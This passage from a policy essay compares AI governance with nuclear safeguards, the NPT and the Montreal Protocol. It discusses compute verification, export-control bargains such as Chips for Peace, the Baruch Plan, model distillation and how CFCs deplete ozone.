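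In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance for failing to declare the reactor or provide its design, as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reported. Naharnet gave the vote as 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China, which can both veto Security Council resolutions, voted against. Mark Hibbs, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2011), correctly predicted that the Security Council would not act.

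Proof came fifteen years later, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government. Inspectors returned in August 2026, and the IAEA established that the former authorities had failed to report a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*). The inspectors found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). One significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes, so Syria had kept about seven significant quantities undeclared, probably for close to two decades. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor had been almost complete and could have produced material for weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

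There was some value in inspectors keeping the question open all that time, but it took an air strike to stop the reactor and a change of government to settle the facts. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, compares this kind of weakness with Russia's protection of Syria over chemical weapons and concludes that enforcement depends heavily on what the great powers want. The problem would be worse for AI because the leading developers are in the United States and China, and each country could veto any Security Council resolution against itself.

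An agreement could include its own penalties instead. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the penalties would be, such as tougher inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, is writing about a deal between the United States and China, where each side would have something to withhold from the other.

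### Compute as the counterpart of uranium

Most proposals for AI inspection involve measuring compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons. Large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and the amount of computing is a number that a rule can specify. Data and algorithms are much harder to control in these ways.

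The supply chain is also very concentrated. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, and three companies dominated advanced production: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. All three depend on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced type. A registry could therefore start at a few factories. Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking, because a registry would be much less effective if many more countries learned to make such chips.

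Chips are easier to count than plutonium powder because each one is a separate object that can carry its own identifier, but inspectors would learn less from counting them. Plutonium is dangerous in itself, so inspectors who know where all of it is have done most of their job. A chip, however, can help train a frontier model one month and forecast the weather the next. Chips are more like centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how operators run them. Inspectors at enrichment plants check that the centrifuges have not produced undeclared material, and inspectors at data centres would likewise have to find out what the chips had been used for.

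Ansari sorts twenty possible tools by how ready they are. The main ones line up with the nuclear steps as follows:

| Nuclear step | Counterpart for compute | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring material and facilities | A registry that follows each advanced chip from factory to destruction, and a list of declared clusters | Needs engineering work but no basic research |
| Material accounting | Usage logs kept by data-centre operators | Cloud companies already keep them for billing |
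| Continuous measurement | Meters on the chip that count operations | Needs research; no working prototype for this purpose |
| Seals and cameras | Hardware attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a record of the software it runs | Exists commercially, but needs research before rival states could rely on it |
| Inspections | Visits to data centres and chip factories | Ready now |
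| Search for undeclared sites | Satellite images, power use and trade data | Ready now for rough detection |

Tools that rely on a cooperative operator or on outside observation are mostly ready, but those that would let a suspicious government confirm what a cluster had computed are not. Heavy power use, for example, can reveal a large cluster but cannot by itself distinguish an AI training run from a climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise them. Attestation has mostly worked for single chips, while a frontier training run uses thousands at once.

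Ansari argues that this hardware should be tamper-evident, like an IAEA seal, so that interference leaves a trace even if nothing can prevent it. This is more realistic than perfect security and may be a better standard, although someone still has to inspect the chips for traces.

Krawec is more cautious about registries than Ansari. Krawec compares 24 IAEA methods with possible AI versions and rates mandatory hardware inventories as low in feasibility, because they would require a body with the power to demand them. The two assessments are compatible, since Ansari mainly asks whether engineers could build the registry and Krawec whether anyone could make companies fill it in.

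### How many chips a large training run needs

The counterpart of the significant quantity would be a number of operations. Suppose an agreement covers any training run of 10^26 operations or more, ten times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

NVIDIA's H100 chip, released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. Chips in a large cluster spend a lot of time waiting for data, so we assume that each achieves 40% of that speed. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds.

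- Operations per chip: 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^21
- Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000

NVIDIA's newer B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at the same numerical precision. The H100 draws up to about 700 watts and the B200 about 1,000. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double the power needed per chip.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for 10^26 operations in 100 days | 29,000 | 13,000 |
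| Power for the whole site | About 40 megawatts | About 26 megawatts |
| Chips after a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency | 9,600 | 4,300 |
| Power after the same gain | About 14 megawatts | About 9 megawatts |

A 26-megawatt site uses about as much power as 20,000 American homes do on average. It needs a substantial grid connection and plenty of cooling equipment, so it would be hard to hide from a government with satellites. A 9-megawatt site looks much more like an ordinary data centre.

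The lower rows of the table understate the problem. With a threefold gain in efficiency, a developer can train an equally capable model with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. That is under the threshold, so the developer would not have to declare the run. The 8 kg of plutonium in the IAEA's tables doesn't shrink in this way, because it depends on physics and fairly settled engineering.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would bring in more companies and more routine work. Even if the threshold stays fixed, more models cross a line that once applied only to the largest, because the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, according to an estimate Ansari cites. The EU's law allows officials to update its threshold but contains no automatic formula for doing so. Daley adds that some newer models gain abilities by computing for longer when they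 answer a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include. He considers training compute a useful early warning for the near term but doubts that it will last as a measure.

Inspectors would also have to work quickly. In this example, the equivalent of the IAEA's conversion time is the length of the training run, which is at most 100 days. An annual stocktake might be enough for natural uranium, but here it would often happen after the developer had finished the model and copied the weights. Daley therefore wants checks during training, with a quick procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

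### What inspectors would learn along the way

IAEA inspections may not be the closest precedent for inspecting computing power. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that people who draw on nuclear history often mix up two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks civilian activities inside a state, whereas arms-control inspectors check whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit on weapons or tests. An agreement that bound American and Chinese developers would probably be of the second kind, and rivals have more to fear from admitting each other's inspectors than from admitting the IAEA's.

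In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three, and Washington wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than findings from seismology. Every visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides disagreed about procedures and treaty language too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the kind that required inspectors.

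Daley's first warning builds on an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, the political scientists who compared the two superpowers to a cartel. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they argue that a state must reveal enough to reassure its rival, but that the same access can expose weaknesses the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. This trade-off is easier to manage for some weapons than for others. Missile silos are large, fixed and used for nothing else, so satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who looks inside may learn trade secrets.

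The history of biological weapons shows that states may reject inspections they find too intrusive, and that a treaty without inspections can be violated in secret. Wasil and colleagues recount that the United States rejected a proposed verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. The convention still has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a member, and the rest of the world learned of it from defectors.

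A training cluster is harder to inspect than a missile silo but easier than a fermenter. It is big, hot and easy to find, but the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military projects. To confirm that a training run had stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. From the answers, the inspector could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises training.

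Daley's second warning is that better monitoring technology, which could let inspectors learn what they need from farther away, also helps them learn things they were never meant to know. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records, could reveal when a laboratory plans to finish its next model. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might extract from data the rival stored years earlier.

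The third warning concerns who decides when verification is good enough. During the test-ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion, though nobody was sure how practical this would be. Opponents stressed the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, with some objections exposing real defects and others serving mainly to block the agreement.

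He thinks the three problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which renew the fear of spying. On this view, a technically better monitor could even make agreement less likely.

### Could preparation make it manageable?

Baker was more hopeful in 2023. After reviewing how nuclear agreements were verified, he concluded that AI's foreseeable problems could become about as manageable as those nuclear inspectors had already dealt with, if governments prepared. They would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and a first, incomplete inspection system whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will.

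Little of that preparation has happened. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a research field at an early stage, short of people and money. The delay doesn't refute Baker's conclusion, which was conditional, but it does mean that governments could not start using a reliable system as soon as they agreed on one.

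Much now depends on whether engineers can prove compliance without revealing everything else in a data centre. There are reasons to think they can, at least partly. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that it did so correctly, while revealing only the result. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks. He calls it conjecture that anything similar would hold up across a whole agreement against a hostile state, and nobody seems to have demonstrated that it would.

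Daley's vicious circle is plausible, but the nuclear powers eventually escaped it. In 1987, twenty-four years after arguing over whether to allow three inspections or seven, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, whose verification Panda calls extremely intrusive. Technology had improved by then, but Panda thinks the main obstacles to nuclear verification were always political and expects the same for AI. If so, the most useful technical work is the kind that can be ready before the politics change.

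Some monitoring can be done without anyone's permission. Krawec's most feasible proposal is a public version of the IAEA's open-source database, which collects news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day for analysts to check. A research group could build one for AI that tracked new models, chip shipments and data centres. It would miss a great deal, but outsiders could compare its records with any later declarations.

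Joint experiments would require more cooperation, but still no treaty. Daley suggests that chip makers, cloud companies, laboratories and government agencies test what candidate monitoring systems can detect, how fast they work and what information they leak, perhaps in parallel national exercises at first. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested methods later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That group's work took two decades, and Daley thinks an AI counterpart would have to work in much shorter cycles.

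## Would states accept a nuclear-style bargain on AGI, and where does the comparison fail?

States would have to agree to limits on AI before inspectors could check compliance. Several authors have proposed an AI version of the NPT's bargain, in which states would accept limits on the most dangerous systems in exchange for a share of the benefits. The offer would have to attract countries that are behind in AI, but the leading countries may need limits most.

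### Benefits in return for restraint

The name of the best-known proposal comes from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggests that the United States, its democratic allies and most other willing states make three commitments:

1. Each member regulates frontier AI at home, to common safety standards.
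2. The members that gain most from AI share the benefits, especially with poorer countries.
3. Members together keep chips, cloud computing and high-risk model weights away from states that stay outside.

The benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting that regulation. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to frontier hardware and software. That threat would be serious because, by O'Keefe's figures, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

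Poorer members could choose between subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for their own industries, and cash. O'Keefe concedes that some people in these countries think the IAEA's benefit programmes fell short of their promises, and he wants the recipients to lead the drafting of this part of the agreement. He also worries that a recipient could collect chips and weights and then leave. Access to a model on somebody else's servers avoids this because the host can switch it off, but that also leaves the recipient dependent on the host.

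Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe a scheme they call NPT+. A few major powers would develop advanced AI and agree on norms for using it. Other states would go without the underlying technology and receive economic compensation, perhaps including access to the AI through an interface that doesn't give them the model weights. NPT+ deliberately avoids intrusive inspection of the leading powers, which makes it easier for them to accept.

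| | NPT | Chips for Peace | NPT+ for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the restricted technology | Five states that tested a bomb before 1967 | Developers in member states that meet the safety standards | A small club of major powers |
| What the others receive | Civilian nuclear technology | Model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Economic compensation and access through interfaces |
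| What limits the leaders | A duty to negotiate on disarmament | Safety regulation at home, reviewed by experts and other members | Norms of use |
| How members treat outsiders | They restrict nuclear exports | They withhold chips, cloud computing and weights | They restrict exports |

The haves would be the United States and China, which are home to nearly all frontier developers. O'Keefe would build his coalition around American allies, but admits it would be much weaker if China developed its own chip industry and stayed outside. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be in between, because they control parts of the supply chain but don't lead in developing models. Most other countries, including some large and rich ones, would be have-nots.

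The United States has already tried ranking countries this way. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 sorted them into tiers for AI chip exports, and the Trump administration moved to repeal it that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some version of the tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and using chips as leverage over undecided states. It also warned that strict controls would cut American companies off from foreign markets. The supplier therefore also gives something up by restricting exports, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that companies that want to sell will be among those who weaken the regime.

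In the short run, most countries would give up little, since they can't afford to train a frontier model. Their position is much like that of the NPT members that never wanted a bomb. But they may object more to permanently lower status if AI becomes the basis of most industries. Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ would probably divide the world into haves and have-nots whatever its designers did. Countries' willingness to accept a bargain depends largely on whether they can get the benefits of AI without the inputs that create the danger. If ordinary businesses need the same chips as a frontier developer, restricting chips may cost countries more than any compensation would cover.

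### Restraining the leaders

The NPT restrained other states much more than it restrained the five recognised nuclear powers. With AGI, much of the danger may come from whoever builds it first. A developer could lose control of a system while building it, or a government could use its lead to dominate everyone else. A treaty that only kept more countries from training frontier models would not address either risk.

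For Emery-Xu and colleagues, the question is whether the temptation to take risks levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a first strike, an extra warhead was worth little, and they were later able to agree on reductions. Something similar could happen with AI if developers learned to control one class of powerful systems and riskier designs were only slightly better. Limiting the number of developers might then be enough. But if every gain in capability keeps bringing a large advantage, even two or three developers will keep taking risks.

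The leaders would then have to limit themselves, and the precedents are discouraging. Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The major powers banned biological weapons, but these weapons could harm the side that used them, and British analysts thought they added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had largely given up on the idea, and it limited deployment rather than development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look viable.

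The Chemical Weapons Convention is a harder case for the claim that great powers give up only weapons they can replace, because the United States, Russia and China all belong to it and accept inspections. It still fits the claim, since all three also have nuclear weapons. But great powers have so many weapons that almost anything they give up will look replaceable. The pattern is good evidence that governments want to have an alternative before they agree to a ban, but weaker evidence that they would refuse every ban without one.

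Substitutes for CFCs also mattered to the Montreal Protocol. A substitute for AGI would have to provide most of the military and economic advantage with much less of the danger. Specialised systems might do this for some purposes. A general system that developers could reliably control would be better, but nobody can build one yet. Progress in safety research could therefore make a treaty easier to negotiate.

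Emery-Xu and colleagues think limits are easiest to agree on before anyone is clearly ahead. A government that doesn't know whether it will win a race has a reason to insure itself against losing, whereas one with a big lead will want a lot in return for giving it up. But limits also keep rivals close together, so each may gain more by cheating. In her review of the nuclear analogy, Hatz cites modelling by Stafford and colleagues that also found closely matched competitors particularly dangerous.

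### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the leader in nuclear technology, offered to limit itself. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, had asked a panel headed by David Lilienthal how to control atomic energy internationally. The panel proposed an international authority with a monopoly on the dangerous stages of atomic energy production, starting with uranium mining. It rejected a system based mainly on inspecting national plants because it expected endless disputes over which uses were acceptable.

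Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He had added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would not give up its bombs until adequate controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and setting up enforcement afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. Neither side showed any inclination to change its position over the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

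The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's archive which show that Moscow adjusted its public position after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but by early 1947 the plan had failed.

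Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the programme, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons either. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the years 1944 to 1951 and drew the more hopeful lesson that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. The Baruch Plan had broad support, but not from the Soviet Union, which was racing to end the American nuclear monopoly.

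An American offer to freeze frontier AI today would have a similar problem, since the freeze would keep Chinese developers behind. In a 2025 RAND study summarised by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see a deal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

Some Americans have the opposite worry. A writer for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that China would sign an AI agreement, ignore it at home and use the pause to catch up. This argument depends on China being able to cheat undetected, so better monitoring would weaken it. Monitoring would not have resolved the Soviet objection of 1946, because even a freeze that everyone obeyed would have favoured the United States.

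### The need for mutual vulnerability

The Soviet Union already had its own nuclear arsenal when serious negotiations on the NPT began, which Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* dates to 1965. Boudreaux and colleagues trace the treaty to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until those powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" would mean and why restraint would benefit them.

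The political scientist James Fearon argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear weapons may already provide some of the vulnerability that such a bargain needs. He doubts that AGI could plan a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test the plan realistically and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If he is right, the loser of an AGI race could still deter an invasion, and a government could accept limits on AI without its survival depending on them.

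However, governments would have to believe this. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were impossible. Hendrycks and his colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which would rely on the threat of sabotage instead. Nuclear deterrence relied on tested weapons, whereas this version rests on guesses about how much damage sabotage would do and how the victim would respond.

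Emery-Xu and colleagues also reconsider the 1946 idea of an international monopoly. One body would hold the computing power needed for the most advanced AI, so inspectors would not have to judge what each country was doing with its own large cluster. The body could put its data centres where any major power could destroy them if it lost trust in the project. That might reassure governments about a takeover of the body, but whoever captured it could still become extremely powerful. Poorer countries would also have good reason to doubt that they would get a fair share. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say whether a monopoly is more feasible than non-proliferation or verified limits.

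### A technology with many uses

Critics of the nuclear comparison often start from AI's many uses. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn note that nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy and that the most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is still the bomb. AI has uses across the economy, most of them unrelated to weapons. Horowitz and Kahn would rather work through bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and national product regulators, and they consider time spent on an "IAEA for AI" a distraction from that work.

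Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the Kreps and colleagues collection why generality makes arms control harder. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical and closely mixed together, which makes it harder to inspect one without exposing secrets about the other. They call this a "dead zone" for arms control. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, rather than limit AI itself, for instance through separate hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies would join to win government customers and avoid exclusion from profitable markets. This could help with AI weapons, but an AGI that a company built for office work could be dangerous without any military features to mark.

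The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who wrote a history of the IAEA, thinks people exaggerate how clear the line between peaceful and military nuclear use was. In most proliferation crises, governments disagreed about where peaceful use ended. Röhrlich says in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the thresholds came out of political, legal and technical negotiation, and that the regime adopted the instruments states would accept, even if others would have been more foolproof. Governments could negotiate a line for AI too, but they would probably give up more by holding to it, because few businesses have any use for highly enriched uranium and a great many want better AI.

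Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees, as engines and electricity did. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage. This exception matters because OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an IAEA-like body was about superintelligence, and Emery-Xu and colleagues are also concerned with decisive advantages.

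A continuous scale makes it hard to know when to act, since each new model may look like one more step. But regulators often draw lines on continuous scales, such as the IAEA's 20% threshold for highly enriched uranium. The greater difficulty with AI is that nobody knows which level of capability would bring the decisive advantage, or whether developers would recognise it beforehand.

### Copied weights and distilled models

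An export cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no such input. Smugglers have brought advanced NVIDIA chips into China despite American controls, Chinese firms may eventually learn to make comparable ones, and better algorithms reduce how many chips a developer needs. Trained models are also software, which companies usually want to distribute widely to make money. Once a model's weights are public, the cartel can withhold only the chips needed to run it.

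A rival can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities without its weights by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

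In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. According to Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors.

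Distillation is a particular problem for NPT+. Access through an interface is supposed to give the have-nots the benefits without handing over the weights, but a customer with enough access can use the answers to train a rival model. Nuclear suppliers faced a related problem, because spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, and they relied on safeguards to track it. An AI company can limit how much each customer uses, look for suspicious patterns in their questions and withhold the most dangerous abilities. But customers can spread their questions over many accounts, and every restriction makes the benefits less attractive.

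Anyone who copies a model still needs chips to train the new one, and the copy may be worse than the original. Controls on chips and access could therefore slow the spread of dangerous abilities without preventing it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that if a restriction is only partly effective, a government that is short of computing power and afraid of its rivals may cut back on safety to keep up.

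### Private firms and the missing Hiroshima

States controlled the dangerous nuclear technologies when the IAEA took shape in the 1950s, but companies lead in AI, so different people make the most important decisions. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares this with the power of company heads such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to release models that might eventually contribute to harming millions of people. She thinks the comparison rightly draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person.

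The comparison is misleading about how the harm would occur. A nuclear launch kills people directly and within the hour, whereas a released model would do its damage later, when some of its users turned it to cyberattacks or biological weapons against targets that the person who approved the release had not chosen. Gibbons cites two other experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to the public release of a powerful general capability. Rules about who may "launch" a model would therefore cover only part of the problem, because the developer also has to anticipate what strangers will do with it.

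Gibbons also shows how easily officials can use nuclear history to argue for racing. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Whether the nuclear comparison makes people want to limit AI or win the race may depend on whether they think of the NPT or the Manhattan Project.

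An agreement could be easier in one way if companies, rather than governments, lead AGI development. Companies can't ignore the law as freely as governments break treaties, and Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even countries without leading developers can impose billion-dollar fines on multinationals. O'Keefe's scheme would also work best if most frontier development stayed private, because he expects governments to be stricter with companies than with their own projects. This advantage would disappear if governments took over the most powerful systems, which becomes more likely as the systems' military value grows.

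Others object that AI has had no Hiroshima. Several authors in Hatz's review contrast the alarm after the bombings of 1945 with the continuing disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock convinced world leaders to stop proliferation. Several leading figures in the early nuclear age thought they could not prevent the spread of the bomb, and governments took more than a decade to create the IAEA. Eisenhower also proposed the agency to legitimise nuclear technology and to shape the new world order to American advantage.

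A catastrophe was not enough to produce an agreement quickly, but it may have been necessary, since even the governments that rejected Baruch's terms agreed on what the bomb could do. For AI, governments would have to act on forecasts, test results and smaller incidents, which a reluctant government can dispute much more easily than the destruction of a city.

### Preparing for the spread of AI

These leaks and delays are reasons to prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but think people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

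Resilience measures work regardless of who has the model. If someone orders the DNA to make a dangerous virus, a supplier that screens its orders may stop the attack whether the design came from an American model, a distilled copy or a textbook. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a private initiative, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, that promotes such screening. According to that organisation, 94% of countries have no national oversight of research that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A country can start to fix this without agreeing on who belongs in the nuclear-style club or waiting for the United States and China to trust each other.

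The case for resilience is weaker where defence is much harder than attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it would probably be imperative to keep a technology in few hands if it allowed small groups to cause mass destruction and nobody had a defence. Better screening and more secure computers would also do little to stop a government with a decisive military lead, and might not contain a system far more capable than the people defending against it. A bargain between the leading powers would be most valuable in these cases, but each power would also be most reluctant to give up its lead.

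Even leaky controls could be useful against misuse by smaller groups if governments use them to gain time. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay competitors, and say the policy question is then how to use the delay. A government could try to extend its lead, which would give its rivals more reason to race. It could also screen DNA orders and repair vulnerable software, which would still be useful after the controls had failed.

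## What did the Montreal Protocol achieve, and why did states comply?

The Montreal Protocol required the countries that made and used most of the world's CFCs to stop, whereas the NPT required most of its members to forgo nuclear weapons they did not have. The CFC countries did stop, but scholars still disagree about why. The answer matters to anyone who wants to copy the treaty, because a government may accept a small sacrifice for reasons that would never persuade it to make a large one.

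### How CFCs destroy ozone

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they neither burn nor poison people. They put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and, above all, aerosol cans. CFCs are so stable that they hardly break down near the ground. Air currents carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this chlorine would destroy ozone in a repeating cycle:

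1. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
2. The resulting chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

The chlorine atom is not used up in the reaction, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Bromine from halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, has a similar effect.

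The damage is worst over Antarctica, where the ozone hole opens every spring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, explains that a ring of winds there traps air cold enough to form clouds in the stratosphere, and that chlorine and bromine interact with the cloud particles. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so people under a thinner layer get more skin cancer and cataracts. Some CFCs last a century or more, so the ozone layer recovers decades after factories stop making them.

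### Results so far

Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat in November 2026. But WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these chemicals over Antarctica have fallen only about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole appeared.

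WMO, the UN's weather agency, and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of ozone depletion every four years. According to WMO's summary, the 2022 edition projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stay in place. The executive summary of the 2026 edition is already out, and the full report is due at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

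This year's ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records. American scientists attribute its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century. They estimate that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. The size of the hole in a single year depends so much on the weather that it is poor evidence for or against the treaty.

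The protocol has also slowed global warming, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. IISD, a Canadian think tank, cites estimates that the original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cuts hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), should avert another 0.3–0.5°C by 2100. HFCs replaced CFCs in many products and do not harm ozone, but they do warm the climate. The secretariat's higher figure of up to 1°C for the amendment includes the benefit of more efficient cooling equipment. All these figures depend on guesses about how much of each chemical the world would otherwise have used.

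### A treaty that members could tighten

Governments began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to cooperate on research, exchange information and later negotiate more specific agreements, called protocols. The convention did not limit any chemicals, so governments that disagreed about the science could all sign it. It also gave them a permanent forum for discussing their disagreements.

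The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. Industrial countries agreed to halve their CFC production and consumption by 1998 and to freeze the main halons from 1992. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the 50% cut as a compromise between an American proposal for 95% and a European one for a freeze.

Halving CFCs would not have saved the ozone layer, so the protocol's success depended heavily on how easily members could tighten it. They can do this in two ways. An "adjustment" speeds up the schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes most of the developing members and most of the others. The change then binds every member about six months later, including those that voted against it, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an "amendment",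 which binds only the states that ratify it. In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and two years later they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

Three expert panels supply the evidence for these decisions, covering atmospheric science, effects on health and the environment, and technology and economics. The technology panel, many of whose members come from the industries concerned, reports on which uses have workable substitutes and what switching would cost. These members have commercial interests, but they also know when a producer is wrong to claim that something is impossible.

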